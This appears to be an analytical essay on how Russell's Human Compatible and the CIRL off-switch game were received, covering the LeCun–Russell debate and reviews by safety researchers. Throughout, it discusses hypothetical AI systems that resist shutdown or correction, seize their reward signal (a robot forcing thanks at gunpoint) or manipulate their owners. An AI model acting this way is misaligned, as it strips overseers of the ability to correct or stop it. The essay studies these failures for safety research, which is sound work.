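In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a New York Times essay, Melanie Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist at Portland State University, discussed one of Russell's examples, a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Such a machine is supposed to have better social skills than any person and a computer's speed and precision, yet lack common sense. Mitchell doubted that these abilities could exist without common sense. She suggested that emotions, biases and a sense of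 self may be what make general intelligence possible. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with these other qualities by living in human society, and that its values and social judgment would restrain it, though she acknowledged that she could not prove this.

With common sense, the climate machine would know that people don't want to die, but that knowledge alone wouldn't make it care, just as a fraudster can understand exactly what the victims want without caring about it. Mitchell's argument also requires that a machine adopt people's values as it learns about them. That might happen if designers arrange it, and Russell's principles are a proposal for doing so.

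Mitchell also expects that nobody will find it easy to "insert" objectives into such a machine, and this remark is more awkward for Russell. He agrees that people can't insert a full list of what they value, but under his first principle designers must still insert one objective, the satisfaction of human preferences. Reviewers friendlier to the book worried about the same step.

### The coffee robot on Facebook

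Russell argued directly with Yann LeCun about motives that autumn. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written in a Scientific American opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread that followed.

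Russell answered by modeling the coffee robot's situation as a simple Markov decision process. There is a small chance that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot a drive to dominate. With a 1% chance of being switched off, the robot gets the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone and every time if it presses the button.

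Zador replied that killing people would rarely be the best plan, because they might retaliate. In the example, if pressing the button gives other people a 5% chance of stopping the robot, the robot succeeds only 95% of the time and does better to leave the person alone. Russell complained that this argument was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3.

Russell and Zador were each right about their own version of the scenario. But Zador's version is safe only while people can fight back, and that protects them less as the robot becomes more capable. Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things to avoid.

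LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well and resented a Vanity Fair interview in which Russell had suggested otherwise. He thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers can put safeguards into the objective and add more later, as societies do with laws. He compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to stop the first.

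The point about delivered coffee is true of tasks that end, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop the robot on its way to the café. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise Russell's side, noted that the second machine could have a wrong objective too.

The remaining disagreement was about safeguards. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as an objective about two years earlier. Russell thought this settled the matter, because competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, but LeCun found it unremarkable because they had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

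The Facebook story supports both of them. Facebook's engineers did choose a bad objective, and they could replace it because the algorithm could not stop them. LeCun came close to saying this near the end of the thread, writing that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so people have to be able to update it. The disagreement, LeCun wrote, was perhaps about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective people can't change. The off-switch game is about that risk, but nobody in the thread mentioned it.

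LeCun also wanted machines to have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. This resembles CIRL, but in CIRL training leaves the robot's objective unchanged and gives it evidence about what that objective is, so the robot has a reason to seek the training. If training would change a machine's objective, its present objective gives it a reason to avoid the training, as with Omohundro's chess robot.

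Bengio liked Russell's approach for a related reason. A machine unsure how its actions will affect people would choose the conservative course. Bengio also suspected that the two sides differed over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance that people can fix the problem, but Russell would not.

### Pointing the machine at a person

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepted more of the argument. In a January 2020 review, McCluskey found Russell "fairly convincing" in arguing that machines designed according to the three principles would be relatively safe, but doubted whether anyone could build them without a long detour from the usual path of AI research. McCluskey gave the principles roughly a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution.

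Designers know how to give a machine an objective by showing it many correct answers or by naming a quantity it can measure, but "whatever humans prefer, judging by their behaviour" fits neither method. A machine would have to learn a great deal about the world before it could represent that objective, and McCluskey couldn't see how it would start learning without some other objective. Perhaps designers could give it an easier one first and replace it later, but they would have to know when to switch.

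The tempting shortcut of having a machine predict people's preferences and then pursue the prediction can make the machine resist correction. McCluskey imagined a naive machine that predicts King Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. If that prediction becomes its objective, the machine will resist evidence that Midas regrets it.

CIRL avoids this by definition, because R's reward depends on θ itself and R's estimate of θ is only a belief. But the definition gives no method for building a neural network that keeps the two separate. Christiano and colleagues' system, for example, optimized for its latest estimate of the reward.

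If designers could keep the reward signal separate from the real reward, they would also solve wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of the signal. Both McCluskey and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by Scott Alexander, singled this out as an attraction. Suppose a robot's reward is hearing its owner say "thank you". A strong enough robot could get more thanks by holding the owner at gunpoint than by taking out the rubbish. Russell answers that the signal only carries information about the real reward. Say the owner gives thanks after 90% of good jobs and 10% of bad ones. A robot that thinks it has an even chance of having done well becomes 90% confident when it hears the words. If it forces the owner to say them, it hears them however well it did, so it gains nothing because it learns nothing about its work.

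Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's center, recommended the book warmly in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019) but put the difficulty about objectives more sharply. Turner asked how designers could specify to a machine which person's preferences it should learn. They would have to do this before the machine had formed its model of the world. Because better predictions help with almost any goal, the machine would keep revising that model. It might end up with one in which nothing matched the designers' idea of "this person", and it would then be inferring the preferences of something that wasn't a person.

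Turner was most bothered by how many parts had to be right at once, including this pointer, the model of human mistakes and the model of what people believe. Turner preferred Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agency. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Turner expected errors in the estimates to make Arthur less useful without turning it against Hugh, because Arthur isn't choosing actions to increase some total over time. A commenter objected that designers would still have to specify what it means for Hugh to consider something at length, and that this didn't look much safer.

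Russell answers doubts about feasibility mostly with an economic argument. Rohin Shah, in issue 69 of the Alignment Newsletter (October 2019), summarised it with the example of an assistant that learns when its owner likes to have meetings. Customers would pay a lot for that, so companies have a strong reason to work on learning preferences. But they have less reason to work on deference, because customers will notice badly timed meetings long before they notice that an off switch is unreliable.

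### Priors that can grow

Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's center, discussed the book in the newsletter alongside CIRL, the off-switch game, Carey's paper on incorrigibility and the Arbital article on fully updated deference. He agreed with the main change of direction the book proposed, then focused on points of disagreement.

One concern was the model that connects people's behaviour with their preferences. Shah thought it extremely hard to get this model completely right. An imperfect model might be enough, since an uncertain machine accepts shutdown and people could then correct its mistakes as they came up, but Shah wasn't sure this would work. Carey's examples give good reason for this doubt, since the error that needs correcting can also make the machine ignore the shutdown command.

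Russell and Shah also differed on how people will build powerful AI. Russell expected it to need several conceptual breakthroughs. Shah could imagine it coming from learning alone, in which case designers would also face the inner alignment problem, where a trained system may pursue something other than the objective they trained it on. A commenter on the newsletter quoted the book's one paragraph on machines nobody understands, in which Russell wrote that "we would be toast" if we had to work out how to control a finished superintelligent machine. He was thinking of copied brains and evolved programs, but a large neural network is closer to these than to a program whose belief about θ an engineer can look up.

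Shah gave little weight to the objection that a learning machine stops deferring, but he explained how Russell's rule of never excluding a possible preference might work. The machine could begin with fairly simple hypotheses and expand the set whenever they explained the evidence badly. As a last resort, it might use something like a universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis some probability and simpler ones more. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation in practice, and it was unclear how it would deal with preferences that change.

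Alexander described the choice of a prior as a dilemma, using another example from the book. A robot has excellent evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't learn this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it may learn only what she wanted at a particular time and place, such as in her bedroom at 12:08 a.m. on January 14.

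An expandable prior avoids most of this because it doesn't treat all possibilities as equally likely. Suppose the robot gives the simple rule a probability of 99% and the weekday rule 1%, and each choice it sees on a weekday is ten times as likely under the weekday rule as under the simple one. After three such choices, the odds are 1,000 to 99 in favour of the weekday rule, so the robot gives it a probability of about 91%. A rule about one minute in one bedroom might start at one in a billion, and would stay negligible unless the evidence strongly favoured it.

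This works only if those likelihoods are about right in R's model of human behaviour. Another commenter on the newsletter raised much the same worry as Armstrong and Mindermann, that a machine could predict people well and still attribute the wrong values to them.

In Alexander's account of deference, an AI starts turning a dog into paperclips, and the owner shouts and lunges for the switch. The AI concludes that continuing must be making things worse by the owner's standards, so it is willing to let the owner turn it off. Like Russell's Scientific American article, this vivid example doesn't allow for an owner who presses the switch by mistake.

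### A bigger request than it looks

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed *Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias in 2020. He thought that Russell was asking for much more than the book admits. The book quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics about AI risk want a couple of bright people to start on the problem without any panic, and that believers want the same. But Russell also wants AI and its neighbouring fields to give up simple fixed objectives, such as minimising travel time in a GPS. As Hanson read the proposal, every automated decision would have to consult one enormous model of everything that all people want, inferred from everything they have ever done.

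Russell had compared superintelligence to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, which nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with. Hanson thought a better comparison was a warning in the year 1500 about nuclear weapons, because people then could have done little with it and would have done best to gather general resources and wait until they knew more.

Hanson overstates what the proposal demands. Russell worries about machines with a wide scope of action, so a GPS is hardly an urgent case. A machine with uncertain objectives also doesn't need to know everything people want, because it can ask them. In the Facebook thread, Russell suggested that such machines should leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them.

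The argument about design is stronger. Eric Drexler had suggested that advanced AI might consist of many narrow services, none of which acts on the world as a whole. Each service might then be safe enough with a simple objective. Hanson and McCluskey both raised this possibility, and McCluskey expected that if Drexler's approach could produce human-level AI, people would adopt it sooner than Russell's.

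Hanson also disputed Russell's case against robots that are loyal only to their owners. Russell feared that such a robot, Robbie, would steal for its owner, Harriet, or at least jump queues for her. But Russell also said that Robbie must show Harriet some extra loyalty or nobody would buy it, and Hanson argued that any extra weight on her welfare would again lead Robbie to steal. For example, if Robbie values a stranger's welfare half as much as Harriet's, taking 100 units from the stranger to give to her has a net value of 100 − 50 = 50, so Robbie would do it.

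One commenter suggested solving this by having Robbie weigh harm to others differently from help. Suppose Robbie counts harm to strangers double and help to them at half. Theft is then worth 100 − 200 = −100, so Robbie doesn't steal. It still cooks Harriet a dinner worth 10 to her instead of doing something worth 15 to a stranger, because it counts the 15 as 7.5. This approach needs a baseline that separates harming someone from failing to help, which is difficult to define.

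Hanson also replied that Robbie would be one of many robots. If nearly everyone had one, the robots would watch each other and discourage cheating, much as human servants and their employers do now. Shah had made a similar point, but cautioned that the result depends on whether AI does more to help people break social norms or to help catch those who do.

### What reached the public

Newspaper reviews of *Human Compatible* were mostly favourable. In the Guardian, Ian Sample called it "the most important book on AI this year", and in the Financial Times, Richard Waters praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". James McConnachie of The Times was less enthusiastic, and thought the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. The judges of the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award had longlisted the book in August 2019, two months before publication.

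John Gilbey, a computer science teacher at Aberystwyth University, reviewed *Human Compatible* for Times Higher Education in December. He admired the book and mentioned its principles as a potential strategy. But he wrote that the core question is whether AI will support humanity's ambitions or concentrate on its own goals and out-evolve us, whereas Russell's main worry is a machine that faithfully pursues the goal people gave it.

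Kanta Dihal, reviewing *Human Compatible* for Physics Today in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), praised its explanation of inverse reinforcement learning and found the book surprisingly funny. But Dihal complained that too many people write about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice is more pressing. Alexander had nearly the opposite complaint, that the chapter on present misuses of AI seemed to exaggerate dangers such as deepfakes, and that safety researchers might lose credibility if those fears later looked silly.

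Dihal also warned readers that Russell's "definition of intelligence" was confusing, but mistakenly quoted his definition of beneficial machines, which calls machines beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve our objectives. The book's definition of intelligent machines is almost the same, except that it says "their objectives". Russell's whole proposal is to replace intelligent machines, in this sense, with beneficial ones.

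The Spectator Australia described a paperclip machine that disables its own off switch, and loosely summed up Russell's answer as "a kind of epistemic humility". Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, welcomed the book as vindication of very similar ideas in a paper that had won a safety prize at a 2012 conference but that most people had since forgotten.

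Reviewers paid much less attention to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game itself. Of the eight reviews and essays by Mitchell, McCluskey, Turner, Shah, Alexander, Hanson, Gilbey and Dihal, only three mention it. Turner names it in passing as the basis of Russell's plan. Alexander explains the idea but skips what he calls "a lot of controversial math", and refers interested readers to Yudkowsky's article. Only Shah explains that the human can teach the robot, and that the off-switch result depends on a rational human. Alexander's joke about sceptics and believers also appears in three of the eight.

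Two of the three who mention CIRL had worked at Russell's center. Shah put the newsletter's readership at about a thousand people, while Russell's TED talk has had well over a million views. The public mostly heard that a machine with the wrong objective is dangerous, and sometimes that a machine should be unsure what people want. People who read only Gilbey or Dihal would not have known there was a theorem to debate.

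## Why many judged the framework foundational

AI safety researchers had been arguing about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) for three years when Russell's book came out. Many came to treat it as a foundation for other work, but their early praise was more modest.

In September 2016, three months before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented CIRL at NIPS, Armstrong criticised the idea in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), posted on an alignment research forum. In the comments, Armstrong still called CIRL "a decent step forwards", though a smaller one than its inventors seemed to think. Another commenter, orthonormal, reported that Hadfield-Menell knew about the difficulties with irrational humans and planned to work on them. Orthonormal added that a talk by Hadfield-Menell on the shutdown problem "doesn't solve the problem entirely" but had made approaches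 like CIRL look much more useful.

Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, put CIRL first among six papers relevant to long-term safety. It was one of only two from the main conference, and the rest came from workshops. Krakovna was happy to see so much safety work at NIPS and called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) a promising approach, but four of the six papers were about IRL, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the next year.

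In a November talk at the University of Cambridge, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, Ngo (2017) discussed the off-switch paper together with Soares and colleagues' paper on corrigibility and Carey's reply. Ngo said in summary that IRL can help with the shutdown problem in some cases, and that people disagreed about whether it can guarantee corrigibility in all cases.

Later writers made larger claims for CIRL. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) concluded that every approach surveyed could be cast as a version of it. Russell's center, CHAI (2020), wrote in a progress report that its researchers had formally shown this for "many settings explored by other AI safety research groups". Both claims came from people close to the framework's inventors, since Carroll published with the center the year after the survey. Outside Berkeley, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind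 gave CIRL more limited credit in 2018, for two insights behind their own research plan. Their credit counts for more because they had chosen a different method.

### Arguments that people could check

Carroll observed that the field had no single accepted definition of AI alignment. CIRL provided a precise definition, and the discussion below Armstrong's post shows why that was useful.

Armstrong feared that a CIRL robot would manipulate people. If one reward function is especially easy to maximise, the robot might force the human to confirm it as the right one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that CIRL treats what the human wants as a historical fact, which the robot can't change by making the human say something.

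In Taylor's example, R thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. The person will then report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not R gives them the drug. Giving it is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 on average, and R would learn just as much without giving it, so R doesn't.

Paul Christiano explained the general principle that if H's values are fixed before R first acts, R's belief after any action will on average equal its belief beforehand. In Taylor's example, the person says yes with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which raises R's estimate to about 73%. A no lowers it to about 14%. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 40%. R therefore can't expect to push its belief towards a convenient answer. Christiano wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian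 machine that manipulated people in the way Armstrong described.

Armstrong replied that the trouble returns if the robot assumes people are perfectly rational. A robot with a sensible model of people would infer that someone who says they are happy at gunpoint is lying, but this robot would conclude that people enjoy being threatened. Christiano agreed that specifying how people's behaviour depends on their preferences is "very difficult", and suggested that Armstrong criticise IRL for that directly. Taylor thought the biggest problem was that even unlimited data might not reveal the right combination of preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general form of this the following year.

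The discussion began with a robot manipulating its owner and ended with the narrower question of whether designers can give the robot a good enough model of the human. The definition allowed this narrowing by fixing in advance what the human wants.

Wei Dai, another participant, thought some variant of CIRL might be enough, together with solutions to other technical problems, if people had well-defined values and made predictable mistakes. But Wei Dai worried that the definition left out people's uncertainty about their own values, and expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities that AI would help with. Wei Dai thought researchers who didn't mention this might give policymakers and other researchers the wrong impression. Christiano had once discussed the matter with Russell, and understood him to think that a machine could learn how people want to deliberate about their values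 and then deliberate that way. Christiano found this reasonable, though it requires R to learn something much harder than whether its owner wants paperclips or staples.

### A reason to leave the switch alone

The shutdown result raised Orthonormal's opinion of the framework. Earlier researchers had found a way to make a machine indifferent to its off switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a case in which the machine would have an incentive to let people use the switch.

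Daniel Filan, another of Russell's doctoral students, interviewed Hadfield-Menell about this in 2021 for AXRP, a podcast on existential risk from AI. Hadfield-Menell said that Soares and colleagues' paper had inspired the off-switch game, and that the two models are very similar but make different assumptions about what the machine can learn. In Soares and colleagues' model, the machine can't learn about its utility function from a human's behaviour. If the machine can't learn any more about what is valuable, indifference is the best a designer can achieve.

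Filan objected that a machine will eventually learn everything it can from human behaviour, and will then be in Soares and colleagues' situation. This is close to the Arbital objection about fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell replied that the machine need not run out of things to learn if people's preferences drift. Suppose R is certain today that its owner wants coffee in the morning, but there is a 5% chance each month that the owner's taste changes. After a year, the chance that it has never changed is only about 54%, so R has a reason to ask again.

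That is a good reply about people, but it doesn't defend the 2016 model, in which θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell also said that nobody would need an off switch if designers had set up the inference correctly and R had resolved its uncertainty. Rohin Shah had said much the same about a machine that is aligned but not corrigible. Hadfield-Menell further concluded that it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit.

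CHAI's progress report summarized the shutdown result as "machines solving an assistance game allow themselves to be switched off". This overstates the result by leaving out the conditions on what the human knows, how rational the human is and what the robot believes at the start. The result improves on indifference when those conditions hold, and researchers who praised it were right to see it as new.

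### One model for many kinds of instruction

People can tell a machine what they want by demonstrating a task, answering its questions, stopping it or writing a reward function. Researchers had usually studied these methods separately. In a CIRL game, they are all actions by the human that give the robot evidence about the reward parameters θ, and the robot's questions and its decision to wait are actions too.

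*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, treated even a badly written reward function as evidence of what its designer meant. Hadfield-Menell described the paper's setup to Filan as a CIRL game with two phases. H first writes a reward function that works well in a training environment. R then has to act in a new environment, and infers what H could have meant from the function and the environment H wrote it for.

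In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach pots of gold quickly while mostly keeping off the grass. The training environment contains only dirt, grass and gold, but the robot is later sent to Hawaii, where there is lava. The designer never thought about lava, and because there was none in training, any reward value for it would have produced the same behaviour there. The value the reward function assigns to lava is therefore arbitrary.

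A robot that is uncertain about the value of crossing lava can still walk into it. Suppose the route across the lava takes 4 steps and the detour takes 10, each step loses 1 point, and the robot assigns equal probability to the crossing being worth 20 or −20. The two possibilities cancel out, so the short route is worth −4 on average and the detour −10, and the robot crosses the lava. If it instead chooses the route with the better worst case, it compares −24 with −10 and takes the detour.

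Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at this kind of cautious planning failed, and finding out why took a long time. Adding the same constant to every score under one reward function doesn't change the behaviour that function recommends, so R can't learn the constant from H. But the constant can change which case looks worst. Subtracting 100 from both routes' scores under the hypothesis that lava is good makes them −84 for the short route and −110 for the detour. These are now the worst cases for both routes, so R chooses the lava again. The repair was to pick one outcome whose value all the candidate reward functions must agree on. That choice also determines what R falls back on when it is very unsure, so a designer who wants a different fallback has to specify it.

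The same model covers both narrow and broad assistants. Filan asked whether CIRL, for a robot that helps design computer chips, was about learning that one task or everything its owner cares about. Hadfield-Menell answered that it could be either. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, and the main difference is what the robot can do. A robot that can only change circuits gains nothing by learning its owner's taste in music, so it learns about chips without anyone telling it to limit itself.

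This breadth is useful for comparing methods, because researchers must state what H knows, what H can do and how R interprets it. But it is weak evidence that CIRL is the right way to build a machine. If every approach is a version of CIRL, including the ones that fail, then calling a system a CIRL game is no reason to trust it.

The model's breadth also depends on how people read θ. Hadfield-Menell offered Filan two readings, neither of which satisfies all the assumptions of the original game. In the first, θ stands for what would really be good for a person overall. It might plausibly stay fixed, but the person can't simply observe it, and its connection with behaviour could be very complicated. In the second, θ stands for how the person feels from day to day, which makes the usual assumptions about behaviour more reasonable but means that θ changes.

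Later papers relaxed the framework's assumptions one at a time. "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit", by Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, considers a human who has to learn what they like by trying things. A robot that watches a regular customer choose tea can infer that the customer likes tea. If the customer is a visitor from another planet who has never tried tea or coffee, the first choice reveals very little about their tastes, and the robot should wait until the visitor has tried both.

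### A conference, a grant and a textbook

The definition, the shutdown result and the breadth of the model all bear on whether the framework is correct or useful. Researchers also valued it for reasons that mostly concern its influence.

One reason was that NIPS had accepted the CIRL paper. Krakovna was pleased to see safety papers there, and Hadfield-Menell's later interview with Filan helps explain why. He said that existential risk was close to taboo among AI researchers in 2015. Part of the motivation for CIRL was to study the limits of people's ability to communicate their goals to advanced machines, which he said was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". That helps explain why the published paper says so little about humanity's future. Its acceptance showed other researchers that they could publish on value alignment at a leading conference, though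 the reviewers had not been asked to judge whether the model would make advanced AI safe.

CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced on August 29 that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder, had awarded the center $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives as the main reason that an academic center would help establish AI safety as a field, by making it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and work on it full time. It does not present the grant as an endorsement of CIRL, though three of the center's leading researchers were among CIRL's inventors. Its list of possible research topics includes inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video, but not CIRL by name.

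The other main reason was Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and considered him a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. It estimated a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over another five years, more than twice the original amount.

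Russell's standing rested mostly on earlier work. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) introduced him to the Future of Life Institute's readers as the co-author of the standard textbook for AI students, who had lately become a strong advocate for safety research. Because he had taught the field to use fixed objectives, his warning about them was hard to dismiss as ignorance. His expertise was a good reason to listen to the argument, but it couldn't ensure that R's prior was correct.

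Hadfield-Menell said the off-switch paper was written partly to convince AI researchers whom Russell had been debating, because a "relatively clear observation about incentives" kept meeting resistance. When Filan asked whether it had worked, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really", and thought that the paper had made its case but that its intended readers had moved on to other concerns. Many of them, in Hadfield-Menell's account, had feared that talk of danger would cause another collapse in research funding. Hadfield-Menell also thought that the paper and others like it had arguably helped make the subject respectable.

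The first part of that explanation is doubtful. LeCun and Zador were still arguing with Russell about the coffee robot in 2019, and no one in the thread mentioned the off-switch game. At least some of the paper's intended readers were therefore still debating that example, and they may never have read the paper.

### A way to state the problem

Wei Dai had worried that people would mistake CIRL for a solution. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Building a current AI system as the solution to an assistance game would "not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own", because nobody knew how to keep track of uncertainty about goals well enough in a system capable of posing a threat. Researchers could use the theory to identify which properties to aim for and which research to fund, such as better ways of estimating uncertainty about what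 people want, but it didn't tell them how to achieve those properties. Hadfield-Menell was more optimistic about nearer-term products, including recommendation systems that could pursue something better than clicks.

The analysis separates two kinds of information a machine needs. The first is how the world works, for example that draining a pond will prevent a flood. The second is how to value the result, since the pond's owner may love the frogs that live there. Machines can gather enormous quantities of the first kind from sensors and records, but the second has to come from people, who have limited time and can't imagine every situation in advance. Hadfield-Menell therefore suggested limiting what a system does, such as how quickly it changes the world, according to how much it knows about people's goals.

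Economists know a similar problem from contracts, which can't cover everything that might happen. Few contracts signed in 2019 covered a pandemic lockdown, except perhaps in a vague clause about acts of God. Hadfield-Menell compared a reward function to such a contract. Its designer leaves most situations out, and an assistance game is a way to study how the machine should behave in them.

The 2016 paper largely supports its inventor's description of CIRL, five years later, as a tool, which might otherwise look like a retreat from a larger claim. The paper offered CIRL as a definition of the value alignment problem and warned that finding the best pair of policies was not the same as solving the game. Russell went further in his TED talk and in *Human Compatible*, where he presented the same ideas as a proposal for how to build AI. Readers who first met the ideas there had good reason to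 think CIRL was meant as a solution.

The distinction also helps explain the framework's later history. When Laidlaw and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings, they meant using them to build assistants. Other researchers, including Garber and colleagues, had continued to use the games for analysis, and both of the 2026 papers on two-sided games start from the original definition.

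### Depth, framing and robustness

People often judged the framework by different criteria. Conference reviewers asked how deep and new the theorems were. Safety researchers like Armstrong and Carroll asked whether CIRL was a good way to describe the problem, and MIRI asked what would happen if the designers had made a mistake.

The off-switch theorem has little mathematical depth. Its proof takes four short steps, and Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the underlying point about incentives was "frankly not that hard to show with math". But its simplicity makes the problem easier to present, and Hadfield-Menell thought the game was powerful because people could explain it to friends with no technical background.

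The framework also does badly on robustness. When MIRI announced Carey's paper, it warned that the incentive to obey a shutdown instruction "is not robust to model mis-specification".

These verdicts are compatible, because a theorem can be easy to prove, change how people think about a problem and still not hold for a machine with a sign error. If "foundational" means that other researchers could build on the framework, the second verdict matters most, and later work supports it. MIRI's question matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on such a machine.

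Filan was nervous about a robot that weighs a shutdown order against its own opinion, and would have preferred one that simply obeys. Hadfield-Menell took this concern seriously. He pointed to his paper with Milli on obedience, and said that a robot should use its own judgement only if its designers think they have identified the features that matter. This is sensible advice, but it relies on designers to notice when their own model is incomplete, and the designers of Carey's faulty robot would have thought theirs was fine.
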